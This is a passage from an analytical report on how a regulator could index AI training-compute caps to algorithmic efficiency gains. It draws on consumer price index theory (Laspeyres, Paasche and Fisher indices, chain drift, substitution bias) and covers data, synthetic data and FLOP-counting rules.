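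The last column of the table gives the base-year computation that would have bought the performance each cap now allows. It should be 10^24.

| Scale at which the regulator measures the gain (FLOP) | Measured gain | New cap (FLOP) | Equivalent base-year FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20, small experiments | 0.4x, treated as no gain | 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 10^22 | 2x | 5 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^24, the cap | 10x | 10^23 | 10^24 |
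| 10^26, the frontier | 50x | 2 × 10^22 | 8.4 × 10^22 |

The new method looks worse than the old one in small experiments. A regulator who relied on those experiments would leave the cap unchanged, since developers could keep using the old method. That cap would allow performance equal to that of a base-year run 35 times larger than intended. Relying on the frontier measurement would lead to the opposite mistake, a cap five times too low. Effective compute would then be about twelve times too low, because a smaller run also benefits less from the new method.

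"The gain at 10^24 FLOP" is ambiguous because the old and new methods use different amounts of computation to reach the same performance. On the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, extrapolated far beyond their data, an LSTM trained with 10^24 FLOP would match a transformer trained with about 1,200 times less, while a transformer trained with 10^24 FLOP would match an LSTM trained with about 19,000 times more. If the base-year method were the LSTM, K_0 would be LSTM computation, so the right divisor would be 1,200 and the new cap about 8 × 10^20 FLOP. Dividing by 19,000 would make the cap about sixteen times too low. Researchers often state gains at the newer model's computation, so a regulator can't divide by a published gain at 10^24 FLOP without checking which model's computation it refers to.

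The Chinchilla correction is a more realistic case because it needs no comparison with LSTMs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a formula for the efficiency gain, f(C), which is about 1.2x at 10^20 FLOP, 3.4x at 10^22, 17.6x at 10^24 and 130x at 10^26. These values assume that Hoffmann's loss equation is exactly right at every scale. If developers had followed the Kaplan rule perfectly in the base year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 5.7 × 10^22 after the correction, but it would stay at 10^24 if the base year came after the correction.

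A base year before an important discovery leads to very different caps from one after it. That would be true even if gains were the same at all scales, because choosing the later year means allowing a higher level of performance, but the same adjustment would then apply to every threshold in a law. Under the Chinchilla correction, however, the MIRI draft's upper limit of 10^24 FLOP would fall by a factor of 17.6, and its lower threshold of 10^22 by a factor of 3.4. The upper limit would become 19 times the lower threshold instead of 100 times. If the coalition divided both by the index for the upper limit, the lower threshold would be five times too strict, so a law with several thresholds needs an index for each.

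### Whether a binding cap slows the gains

Past efficiency gains came while training runs were growing, and a cap stops that growth for everyone it binds. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026), by the research organisation Forethought, concludes that a hard cap would work better than earlier estimates implied. It uses figures from an earlier version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, in which the gain from 2017 to 2025 was 21,400x along the historical path of growing computation but 155x with computation held at 10^18 FLOP.

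These totals correspond to 3.5x and 1.9x a year. Over five years, the first rate would reduce a cap of 10^24 FLOP to 2 × 10^21 and the second to 4.3 × 10^22. Forethought adds that nearly all of the 155x comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, so the rate at constant computation would be far lower without it. The annual rate also depends on the starting date. Epoch AI reports that the paper's first version equates a total gain of just over 20,000x with 2.23x a year, which implies a period of more than twelve years instead of eight.

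The part of the argument about measurement is right. A historical rate mixes the discovery of methods with growth in the runs that use them, and only discovery changes F_t(y*), so extrapolating that rate makes the cap too tight. But this error does not depend on whether the cap binds. The correct index holds performance fixed at y* even while the largest runs continue to grow, so a regulator can avoid the error by measuring the gain at the cap.

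Gundlach and colleagues suggest that limits on computation, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress, because without enough computation researchers can't recognise a method that helps only at large scale. That is plausible for frontier models but less so for capped ones. A method whose advantage appears only above 10^24 FLOP would not help developers who train below that level, and they could still discover methods that work at the cap by testing them there. They would make fewer discoveries if each tightening of the cap also shrank the experiments they were allowed to run, or if research depended on profits from ever larger models. Neither paper measures these effects.

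Efficiency also continues to improve when computation is held constant. Patel and Han's estimate of 1.57x a year comes from fixed budgets, so it does not depend on runs getting larger. If that rate held at 10^24 FLOP, it would lower the cap to about 10^23 in five years, close to the figure from the spurious 63 per cent but for a legitimate reason. Ho points out in Epoch AI's newsletter that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training computation, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Gains from data may also vary with scale. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that filtering helps small runs but loses its value in sufficiently large ones.

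Mixture-of-experts designs may have contributed more than the constant 2x gain underlying the zero growth rate. Forethought cites two papers with estimates of 7x at 10^22 FLOP and 20x at 10^20, and in both the gain increases with scale. The estimates conflict, but either would weaken the finding of zero growth relative to dense transformers. Growth for a fixed design at a fixed level of performance would still be zero by the definition of the index. If developers had adopted mixture-of-experts after the base year, a 2x gain at the cap's scale would halve the cap to 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and a 20x gain would reduce it to 5 × 10^22.

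Past progress at constant computation could also mislead in the other direction. Forethought argues that each level of computation may have its own stock of useful methods, so the next methods need not resemble the last ones. In these experiments, progress came in a few large jumps with long quiet periods between them. Adjusting the cap at an average rate would make it too tight in the quiet years and much too loose after the next advance as large as the transformer. This is a reason to measure the gain again at the cap's level of computation and to extrapolate only until the next measurement.

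MIRI supports its proposed restrictions on research with an estimated gain in algorithmic efficiency of 3x a year, but Forethought thinks scale-dependence makes the restrictions less necessary. That follows for steady progress, but a rare discovery that cut the compute requirement a hundredfold in one step would still defeat the cap. A coalition worried about such jumps would therefore have a reason for restrictions even if the average yearly gain were low. For a threshold that rises with the frontier, Forethought expects restrictions to achieve less, because larger runs make scale-dependent methods both more valuable and easier to notice.

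### Sensitivity to the dates compared

An index over a short period can depend heavily on its first and last months, even when the performance level is fixed. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses 21,024 posted prices and 4,605 benchmark scores to build a monthly price index for AI services, adjusted for the capability of the models on sale. The index measures what buyers pay to use models, not training efficiency, but building it involves the same difficulty of comparing products that change quickly.

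From January 2025 to July 2026, the adjusted price per token fell by about 40 per cent a year (0.51 in natural logarithms). Starting one month later reduces the rate to 35 per cent (0.43). Extending the original period to August 2026 raises it to 52 per cent (0.73), but the source of the price data changed that month, and the median price of models listed in both July and August did not change. Two of the 18 monthly changes up to July 2026 account for half of the decline over that period. If training efficiency improved at these three rates, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would fall to 3.6 × 10^23, 4.2 × 10^23 or 2.3 × 10^23 after two years.

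The estimated trend in the price per completed task changes direction with the length of the estimation window. This price depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens a model uses, which is high for models that reason at length. Zhu re-estimated the relation between price and capability over rolling windows. With 7-month windows, the series starts in September 2025 and rises by 0.79 a year. With 13-month windows, it starts in March 2026 and falls by 0.48 a year. The first version of the paper used the shorter window to argue that the price per task had stopped falling while the price per token dropped. With the longer window, the price per task fell faster than the price per token.

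Zhu has since withdrawn the claim because the confidence intervals for both windows include zero. The token counts also came from a single measurement in July or August 2026, which was applied to earlier months. The reversal therefore shows the risk of relying on short series, but does not establish whether the price per task rose or fell. A regulator who had picked one window in advance and published only that result would not have seen the problem.

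The choice of tests that connect early and late models also matters. Zhu removed six older benchmarks that showed signs of contamination, meaning that models may have seen the questions in training. The ranking of models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998, but the estimated yearly price decline slowed by between 0.17 and 0.51, depending on how the calculation treated errors in measured capability. The interval around the 0.17 figure, which comes from the method Zhu specified in advance, includes zero. A price index depends on the distances between models on the capability scale, which can change even when the ranking is stable. The Rosetta method is sensitive to these distances too when it converts capability into computation, because its yearly gain depends on how far apart it places base-year and current models.

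## Fixed and chained indices

A cap may stay in force for many years, and a regulator can measure progress over that time in two ways. A fixed index compares each year directly with the base year. A chained index multiplies together the year-to-year changes, so the regulator can update the tasks, the performance level or the reference model at each link. The two methods can produce different results from the same data, and price statisticians have worked out when this happens.

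### Two baskets, two answers

The Laspeyres index prices the basket that households bought in the base year, and the Paasche index prices the basket they buy now. With p for prices, q for quantities and Σ for a sum over all goods,

P_L = Σ p_1 q_0 / Σ p_0 q_0

P_P = Σ p_1 q_1 / Σ p_0 q_1

Suppose a household buys 6 kg of beef at 10 euros per kg and 8 kg of chicken at 5 euros per kg, spending 100 euros. A year later, beef costs 15 euros per kg and chicken still costs 5. The household now buys 4 kg of beef and 12 kg of chicken, spending 120 euros.

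P_L = (15 × 6 + 5 × 8) / (10 × 6 + 5 × 8) = 130 / 100 = 1.30

P_P = (15 × 4 + 5 × 12) / (10 × 4 + 5 × 12) = 120 / 100 = 1.20

The economist Erwin Diewert led the drafting of the theory volume of the IMF's *Consumer Price Index Manual* (2025), which the International Monetary Fund and five other organisations produce for statistical offices. In a draft chapter, *Consumer Price Index Theory* (Diewert, 2021), he calls the two formulas equally plausible and recommends their geometric mean, the Fisher index:

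P_F = √(P_L × P_P) = √1.56 ≈ 1.25

The Fisher index passes the time-reversal axiom, which both of its components, the Laspeyres and Paasche indices, fail. According to the IMF's *Updating CPI Weights and Linking New to Previous CPI Series*, Laspeyres is an upper bound on the true cost-of-living index and Paasche a lower one, because households buy less of what becomes relatively expensive. The chapter recommends the Fisher index or one of two close relatives as the target. In 1976, Diewert named such formulas "superlative" because they closely approximate a cost-of-living index without assuming much about what households prefer. Statistical offices can seldom publish a superlative index on time, since figures on current purchases arrive late.

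The same two formulas apply when a regulator averages efficiency gains across tasks. Laspeyres is an arithmetic average of price ratios weighted by base-year spending, and Paasche is a harmonic average weighted by current spending. Because the FLOP requirement is the reciprocal of the efficiency gain, an arithmetic average of requirements corresponds to a harmonic average of gains, and vice versa. In the earlier example, with gains of 20x, 3x and 2x and equal weights in both years, a Laspeyres index of FLOP requirements implies an average gain of 3.4x, and a Paasche index implies 8.3x. The Fisher index implies 5.3x, which lowers a cap of 10^24 FLOP to 1.9 × 10^23.

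### Prices that return to their starting point

Chain drift occurs when prices return to their base-year level but the chained index does not. In *Scanner Data, Elementary Price Indexes and the Chain Drift Problem* (2021), Diewert gives an example with two products. One always costs 1 and sells 100 units. The other normally costs 1 but is half price in the second period, when shoppers stock up.

| Period | Price of second product | Units sold | Chained Laspeyres | Chained Paasche | Chained Fisher |
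|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5,000 | 0.955 | 0.510 | 0.698 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.872 | 0.512 | 0.979 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 10 | 1.872 | 0.512 | 0.979 |

By period 4 every price and quantity is back where it began, yet the chained Laspeyres index shows prices up by 87 per cent. The first link gives the discount little weight, because shoppers had been buying only 10 units. The second link uses the quantities from the sale, so the return to the normal price counts 5,000 times:

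(1 × 5,000 + 1 × 100) / (0.5 × 5,000 + 1 × 100) = 1.96

The chained Paasche index errs in the opposite direction, and the chained Fisher index ends about 2 per cent too low. All three fixed indices return to exactly 1. Diewert based the large changes in quantity on Dutch checkout data in which a half-price detergent sold about a thousand times its usual volume. He credits Szulc, who called such movements "bouncing" in 1983, with showing how large the drift in a chained Laspeyres index can be.

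Offices chain anyway because old baskets stop matching what people buy. In many economies, Diewert reports, 2 or 3 per cent of the price quotes in a sample disappear each month as products leave the market. If that rate held, 70 to 84 per cent of the original quotes would be gone after five years. The IMF's *Introduction, Overview, and Basic Steps for CPI Development* says offices should update their weights at least every five years, and many now do so more often. When prices and quantities follow smooth trends, chaining also brings the Laspeyres and Paasche indices closer together, because neighbouring periods resemble each other more than distant ones. Diewert therefore recommends chaining in that case but warns against it when prices bounce up and down.

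### Links that multiply exactly

For training computation, one simple rule removes drift altogether. Let F_t(y*) again be the least FLOP that reaches performance y* with the methods known in year t, and define each link as

e_t = F_(t−1)(y*) / F_t(y*)

Multiplying the links from year 1 to year T gives

e_1 × e_2 × … × e_T = (F_0 / F_1) × (F_1 / F_2) × … × (F_(T−1) / F_T) = F_0 / F_T

with every F taken at y*. Each intermediate requirement appears once above the line and once below it, so it cancels. The chained index equals the fixed index E_T(y*), whatever happened in between. The result also holds if y* is a list of minimum scores on several tasks, because F_t is still one number, the least computation that produces a model meeting the whole list.

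Errors in the intermediate years cancel too, provided the regulator uses the same estimate of F_t in both links that contain it. If it makes a new estimate for each link, the errors accumulate. If each link has an independent error of typically 20 per cent, a chain of ten links would typically be off by a factor of about 1.8.

The cancellation fails if a regulator averages the gains on separate tasks at each link, even if the tasks and levels never change. Suppose the computation needed for coding falls fourfold in the first year and then stays constant, while the computation needed for biology falls fourfold in the second year only. Measured directly from the base year, both gains are 4x after two years, so any average of them is 4 and the cap should be 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

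| Rule applied at each link | Yearly link | Chained index after two years | Cap (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| Geometric mean | 2 | 4 | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| Harmonic mean | 1.6 | 2.56 | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| Largest single gain | 4 | 16 | 6.3 × 10^22 |

Diewert cites a 1979 proof that a geometric average with constant weights is the only price index that meets a few basic requirements and always gives the same result whether chained or fixed. He considers such an index unsuitable where spending data are available, because its weights ignore how much people buy. That objection is weaker for a training cap, whose weights would be a policy choice anyway.

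The largest-gain rule suits a cap meant to prevent catastrophe, but it does worst in the table. A regulator who prefers it should chain each task's gains separately and take the largest only at the end. That gives 4x here, the same as the direct comparison.

### How drift enters

Retail prices fall and recover because shops hold sales. Training has no close equivalent, because F_t(y*) can't rise as long as developers remember their methods and may use them, but a legal change could produce one. Suppose a court bans a training dataset in year 1 and an appeal court restores it in year 2. Without the dataset, reaching y* takes twice as much computation, and reaching a higher level of performance takes four times as much. The first link, measured at y*, is 0.5. The regulator then adopts harder tests, and the second link, measured at the higher level, is 4. The chained index ends at 2 and the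 cap at 5 × 10^23 FLOP, although the available methods and datasets are the same as in the base year. If the regulator had kept measuring at y*, the second link would have been 2 and the index would have returned to 1.

Steady progress can also cause drift if the level keeps rising. If each year's new methods cut the computation needed by a factor of 2 at y* but 2.5 at the frontier, then after five years the links that follow the frontier multiply to 98, while the correct index is 32. The cap would be 1.0 × 10^22 FLOP instead of 3.1 × 10^22.

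Updating the reference model causes a different error if a link doesn't start where the previous one ended. A regulator might replace its reference each year with a good public model, because the best recipe is secret, and then compare the next year's best recipe with that model. Let F_ref,t be the computation that year t's reference needs to reach y*. The chained index becomes

(F_0 / F_T) × (F_ref,0 / F_0) × (F_ref,1 / F_1) × … × (F_ref,T−1 / F_(T−1))

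Each extra factor is the ratio of the computation the reference needs to what the best recipe of the same year needs. If that ratio is always 1.5, five links overstate progress by a factor of 1.5^5, or about 7.6. Keeping one reference throughout avoids this compounding.

Changing the tasks also breaks the cancellation, because one link no longer ends with the same requirement that begins the next. A regulator who replaces biology tasks with cybersecurity tasks has started a new index, and multiplying it by the old one assumes that the two sets of tasks demand equivalent performance.

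### A constant level with ageing tests

Statistical offices chain because they want the basket to describe current purchases. A cap that holds capability constant at y* does not require this, so it should use a fixed performance level. In a passage Diewert quotes, the economist Irving Fisher defended chaining in 1911 by saying that using a common base is like comparing two men by measuring each one's height above the floor, when one could stand them back to back. For a cap, the regulator needs the height above the floor, which is how far the requirement has fallen since the base year, and needs the change since last year only as a step towards calculating it.

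While the original test remains valid, the regulator does not need a chained index, because it can set the new cap at the size of the smallest training run that still scores y*. But contamination or repeated tuning can make the test's scores unreliable, and the regulator then has to replace the test without changing the capability level it represents.

Price statisticians face this problem when a product disappears. In an example in the IMF's *Calculating CPIs in Practice*, an index of three products stands at 112.6 in March. One of them, priced at 5.00, then disappears, and its replacement costs 9.00 in April. Treating the replacement as the same product would raise the April index to 152.9. If the statistical office also recorded the replacement's March price of 10.00, it can use each product's own price change, which gives 121.3. This overlap method assumes that the price difference between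 the old and new products reflects their difference in quality, an assumption the IMF considers reasonable only in nearly perfect markets.

For a training cap, the regulator would give the old and new tests to the same models before retiring the old one. The new pass mark would be the score on the new test of models that are exactly at y* on the old one. This method assumes that both tests rank recipes alike, including recipes that developers have yet to invent. Errors would also compound if the regulator set each test's pass mark from the previous test's. On the Rosetta scale, misjudging difficulty by 0.1 capability units in the same direction at each of three test changes would change the cap sixfold.

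A regulator could avoid the compounding by storing several models trained in the base year with about K_0 FLOP and giving every new test directly to them. Each test would then carry only its own error. Price statisticians can't do the same, because they can't observe what a discontinued product would cost today. But the stored models would all use base-year training methods and data, so a test that favoured newer methods would still overstate progress. Checking the match on newer models that reached y* on the old test would help reveal this.

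Another option is to compare all years at once. Price statisticians call such indices multilateral and use them to control chain drift in checkout data. The Rosetta method does something similar when it fits all models and benchmarks together. With these methods, new data can change the results for earlier years. Diewert (2025), in *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction*, calls linking the new results to the old ones the "extension problem". The Australian Bureau of Statistics handles it by recalculating over a moving window of recent periods and joining the latest result to the existing series. A regulator could use a joint fit to calibrate its tests but would still need to read the cap off at y*.

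A fixed level can also become a poor measure of danger. If models became able to do harm in a way that nobody considered in the base year, a test built around y* might miss it. That would be a reason to change the standard, and the regulator should announce the change as a new K_0. If the regulator instead added the new task to the index, it would be presenting a policy decision as a finding about efficiency.

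### Why separate gains don't multiply

An index can also be built by multiplying the gains from individual inventions. Experiments often find a smaller combined gain, so two methods that save factors of 2 and 3 separately may save less than a factor of 6 together. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9x gain from an LSTM to a modern transformer, while the product of the separately measured gains was 21.7x. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would fall to 4.6 × 10^22 if adjusted by the product, and to 1.3 × 10^23 if adjusted by the joint gain.

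Nearly all of the shortfall comes from the four later refinements to the transformer. Their separate gains multiply to 3.55x, but together they were worth 1.33x. Dividing 21.7 by 3.55 and 7.9 by 1.33 gives about 6 in both cases. The size of the shortfall depends on the method, however. Gundlach and colleagues took the joint gains from curves fitted across many model sizes. When they used individual training curves instead, the four refinements together were worth 2.7x, so multiplying the separate gains overstated the joint gain by a factor of only 1.3. The comparison using individual curves is probably fairer, because the separate gains come from experiments on a single model size.

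Patel and Han's results have a similar gap. Their gains of 12.0x from data and 3.7x from recipes multiply to about 44x, while their joint rate of 1.57x a year compounds to about 15x. The first figure would lower a cap of 10^24 FLOP to 2.3 × 10^22 and the second to 6.7 × 10^22. The error bars don't explain the difference, because the product is 26x even at the low end of both separate intervals, while the high end of the joint interval is 20x.

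The comparison is fair only if all three gains refer to the same benchmark score. Patel and Han define a gain by the score that the reference reaches with a given amount of computation. The 2019 recipe scores higher on 2025 data than on 2019 data, so the reference scores match only if each separate comparison held the other ingredient at its 2019 version and all three used the same computation budget. Patel and Han give the separate gains at 10^19 FLOP but no budget for the joint rate, so some of the gap could come from a difference in reference scores.

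If the levels match, the four combinations of recipe and data need the following amounts of computation to reach the same score, with the 2019 pair set at 100.

| | 2019 data | 2025 data |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 recipe | 100 | 8.3 |
| 2025 recipe | 27 | 6.7 |

The new recipe cuts the requirement from 100 to 27 on old data, a gain of 3.7x, but only from 8.3 to 6.7 on new data, a gain of 1.25x. Multiplying the 12.0x gain from new data by 3.7 counts the recipe's gain on old data even though the developer has already switched to new data.

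In symbols, let R_0 and R_1 be the recipe's gain on old and new data, and D_0 and D_1 the data's gain with the old and new recipe. The joint gain J is the same by either route through the table:

J = R_0 × D_1 = D_0 × R_1

These products are short chains, in which the second gain is measured from where the first one ended. R_0 × D_0 is not a chain, because both gains are measured from the 2019 pair. It equals J only if the recipe gives the same gain on both datasets.

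R_0 resembles a Laspeyres index because it holds the other ingredient at its base-year version, and R_1 resembles a Paasche index. The same accounting rule applies in price statistics. In the beef and chicken example, spending rose by a factor of 1.20. Multiplying the Laspeyres price index of 1.30 by the Laspeyres quantity index of 1.00 gives 1.30, which is wrong. Multiplying it by the Paasche quantity index of 120/130 gives the correct factor of 1.20.

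A Fisher-type average treats both versions equally:

R_F = √(R_0 × R_1) = √(3.7 × 1.25) ≈ 2.1

D_F = √(D_0 × D_1) = √(12.0 × 4.0) ≈ 7.0

R_F × D_F always equals J, which is about 15 here, because it is √(R_0 × D_1 × D_0 × R_1), or √(J × J). Averaging is a fair way to measure how much recipes and data each contributed, but it can't improve the cap, because a regulator has to know J to calculate the averages. The work also grows quickly with more than two improvements. Four improvements have 16 combinations to train and 24 orders in which to add them.

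Gains measured separately can overstate progress for opposite reasons. Gundlach and colleagues measured each gain by removing one part from the modern model, as in a Paasche index. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the original. When parts are designed to work together, each looks indispensable if it alone is removed. If Patel and Han instead added each ingredient to the 2019 baseline, their gains more likely overstate progress because better data and better recipes provide some of the same improvement.

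Testing parts one at a time can also understate progress. The optimizer Adam helps transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues note that most of the best LSTMs used other optimizers. A test of Adam on an LSTM could therefore have found almost no gain. Multiplying that result by the transformer's separately measured gain would have missed the gain from using Adam with a transformer.

Patel and Han conclude that recipe and data gains are mostly independent, because adding one effect for the recipe and one for the dataset explains 88 per cent of the variance in benchmark scores across their 49 combinations. But additive effects on scores imply multiplicative efficiency gains only if every combination's score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of computation, and all the lines have the same slope. The joint gain at a given score would then be near 44x. Since the figure is 15x, probably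 the slopes differ, the lines bend, the performance levels don't match, or the remaining 12 per cent of the variance includes an important interaction as well as noise.

For a cap, the regulator should therefore measure the joint gain directly at y*. If only separate gains are available, they can still bound it. The joint gain should be at least as large as the largest separate gain, because a developer can always decline the other improvement. If the improvements overlap, the joint gain is no larger than the product of the separate gains. Patel and Han's figures would then put the cap between 2.3 × 10^22 and 8.3 × 10^22 FLOP, if gains measured at 10^19 FLOP hold at the scale of the cap.

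## Substitution towards inputs the cap does not count

A joint gain measured before a cap takes effect reflects the choices of developers who could buy as much computation as they wanted. Once a cap makes FLOP scarce, developers have a reason to spend more on other inputs that improve a model but do not count towards the cap. They would then need less FLOP for the same performance than the earlier measurements would imply. Price statisticians call this kind of error "substitution bias".

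### Substitution in consumer prices

Substitution bias arises when an index is still based on an old basket after people have switched to goods that have become relatively cheaper. In the earlier beef and chicken example, the price of the old basket rose by 30 per cent, while the Fisher index rose by only about 25 per cent. The best-known estimate of the bias in official figures comes from the Boskin Commission's *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996), a report to the US Senate Finance Committee on the consumer price index (CPI).

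The Boskin Commission estimated that the CPI overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. Substitution between goods accounted for 0.4 points, of which 0.15 came from switching between categories (e.g. from apples to bananas) and 0.25 from switching within them (e.g. from one kind of apple to another). Shoppers' move to discount stores added 0.1 points, and new products and better quality added 0.6. Because the US government raised pensions and tax brackets in line with the CPI, the commission calculated that the bias would add $1.07 trillion to the national debt by 2008.

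Gordon (2021), a member of the commission, later reviewed its critics in *The Boskin Commission Report* and found that hardly anyone disputed the substitution figures. Critics mostly attacked the 0.6 points for quality and new products, which the commission had partly extrapolated from products researchers had studied to products they had not. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which compiles the CPI, did object that people switch easily between white and blue shirts but hardly at all between some medicines. Gordon replies that medicines make up only 1.2 per cent of the index. A regulator of AI training couldn't answer the same objection so easily, because training depends on a few large inputs, and the result changes greatly if one of them is hard to replace.

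The commission recommended using geometric means within categories and a superlative formula, such as the Fisher index, across them. The BLS had made seven changes to its methods by June 1999, according to *Consumer Price Index*, a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. It later introduced a chained index, the C-CPI-U, which takes account of changes in what households buy. The gap between the chained and standard indexes from 2000 to 2006 was so large that Gordon concluded the commission had greatly understated substitution between categories. Partly for this reason, he raised the estimate of total bias for 1995–96 to between 1.2 and 1.3 points.

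### When only one input is scarce

Ignoring substitution makes a consumer price index too high, so pensions linked to it rise too much. It also makes an effective-compute index too low, so the cap falls too little and the adjustment is again too generous.

A simple formula shows how large the error could be. Let C be the FLOP that the cap counts and X an input that it doesn't count, such as expert-made data:

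performance = C^0.7 × X^0.3

If performance stays the same while X rises tenfold, the FLOP needed falls by a factor of

10^(0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 2.7

Suppose a regulator adjusts its cap using an efficiency gain of 3x a year, measured before the cap took effect. After two years its index is 9, and it lowers the cap from 10^24 FLOP to 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. If the cap has also led developers to use ten times as much X, the index should be 24 and the cap 4.1 × 10^22 FLOP. A developer could then match a base-year run of 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP while staying within the published cap of 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

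Past measurements already include any growth in X that occurred while FLOP was plentiful. The bias comes only from the extra growth that the cap causes, and that growth costs money. Under this formula, a developer with $100 million and no cap would do best to spend $70 million on FLOP and $30 million on X. If it had to cut its FLOP by a factor of 2.7, it would need to spend about $26 million on FLOP and $300 million on X to reach the same performance. Rich companies could afford this more easily than poor ones.

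The formula also reveals a gap in the definition of the index. "The least FLOP that reaches y" has no answer here, because a hundredfold increase in X cuts the FLOP needed by 7.2x, a thousandfold increase cuts it by 19x, and the saving never stops growing. Konüs's cost-of-living index avoids this problem because it minimises total spending, which includes every good. A regulator that counts only one input has to state how much of the others it assumes. With F_t(y, X) as the least FLOP that reaches y with a given amount of X, the index that the cap needs is

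E_t = F_0(y\*, X_0) / F_t(y\*, X_t)

where X_t is the amount developers will use under the cap. If the regulator puts the smaller, pre-cap amount into F_t, the index comes out too low.

### How easily inputs replace each other

The example assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. This means that when FLOP becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to X, developers raise the ratio of X to FLOP by 1 per cent. A more general formula allows any elasticity σ other than exactly 1, and approaches the first formula as σ approaches 1:

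performance = (0.7 × C^ρ + 0.3 × X^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here C and X are multiples of the amounts used before the cap. The table shows what happens when X rises tenfold, performance stays the same and there are no other efficiency gains.

| Elasticity σ | Reduction in FLOP needed | Correct cap, starting from 10^24 FLOP | Largest possible reduction, however much X rises |
|---|---|---|---|
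| 0 (no substitution) | 1x | 10^24 | 1x |
| 0.5 | 1.39x | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1.43x |
| 1 | 2.7x | 3.7 × 10^23 | No limit |
| 2 | 186x | 5.4 × 10^21 | No FLOP needed |

If X is a poor substitute, the bias is small and soon reaches its maximum. With an elasticity of 2, developers would need no FLOP once X had risen about elevenfold. Training a model always takes some computation, so an elasticity that high could hold only over a limited range. The evidence on actual inputs suggests which ones could replace a lot of computation, but it doesn't give an elasticity for any of them.

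### What the counting rules leave out

The counting rule determines which inputs fall outside the cap. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act counts computation used in activities and methods meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, including synthetic data generation. Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test that would count computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. It would exclude computation whose results another developer could reuse.

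| Computation | AI Act, Recital 111 | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and other post-training | Counted | Counted |
| Filtering and preparing data | Probably counted, given the general wording | Not counted |
| Generating reusable synthetic data | Counted | Not counted |
| Running a teacher model for its word-by-word probabilities | Probably counted | Counted |
| Training the teacher model | Unclear | Not counted |
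| Failed experiments and discarded versions | Unclear | Not counted |
| Answering users after release | Not counted | Not counted |

The pool of experts behind the study contributed to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on developers' obligations. But the study doesn't represent the Commission's position, and a developer can't assume that the study's exclusions apply in law.

MIRI acknowledges that its draft treaty needs a more precise definition of how to count FLOP. The draft's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training would have to apply to the total across successive rounds, since ten rounds at that limit would add up to a full run at the main cap.

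The count can also change with the type of arithmetic. BitNet, an experimental design, replaces most multiplications with operations on one-bit numbers. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula 6 × N × D could fall as low as 0.16 for such models. A run that would have counted as 10^24 FLOP would then count as 2.7 × 10^22. But they derive the 0.16 from energy use, and a design that uses less energy per operation doesn't necessarily perform fewer operations.

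### Expert-made and curated data

Human work is the hardest input to bring under a FLOP cap. An expert's worked solution uses no FLOP until a model trains on it, however much it improves the model. Companies already buy a lot of this work. Epoch AI reports that Surge AI, a supplier of training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data-related costs. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes a shift from crowdsourced labelling to credentialed specialists. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples.

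Better data has already replaced a good deal of computation. In Patel and Han's small experiments, better data cut the compute needed by 12.0x between 2019 and 2025. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train, with nanochat, a recent small model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and cost $73. The post attributes roughly 8x of this 600-fold saving to better data and the rest to cheaper hardware, better algorithms and faster code, but these figures are guesses chosen to fit the total.

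An index based on past trends would already include these gains, so the bias depends on how much further developers would go if they couldn't buy more FLOP. They would have plenty of money to try. MIRI estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run costs around a million dollars. A company that spends billions on data could therefore spend a thousand times as much on data as on computation for a capped model, so the tenfold increase in the example looks modest.

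Developers may reach a limit on data quality before they exhaust their budgets. Forethought argues that past improvements have brought training data closer to the level of the best human work, and that surpassing that level will be harder because developers can no longer get the knowledge from people or from software people have built. This limit would restrict developers under a cap less than developers at the frontier. If y\* is well below expert level on a task, expert-made data can still help a smaller run reach y\*.

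### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is training material that a model generates. It lets a developer move computation from training, where it counts towards the cap, to an earlier stage, where it may not. Erben and colleagues cite work on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Previously, only models with about 34 billion parameters had scored 80 per cent on it. Fine-tuning on synthetic problems raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45 to 68 per cent, and took about 2 per cent as much computation as the model's original training. Even models with 125 million parameters reached 63 per cent.

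These are gains on one test, and small models still seem unable to reason flexibly across subjects. Synthetic data may therefore substitute well for computation on a single task but poorly across a broad basket of tasks. This limitation matters little if the index follows the most dangerous task, since a developer would need to improve only on that task.

The uncounted computation can be larger than the counted part. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If a developer generates 100 answers for each one it keeps, using a model as large as the one in training, generation uses 200 operations per parameter for every six used to train on the kept answers. When such data makes up a tenth of the tokens in a run of 10^24 FLOP, generating it takes another 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The run would count as 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP under a rule that includes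 generation, and as 10^24 FLOP under the exclusion that Erben and colleagues recommend.

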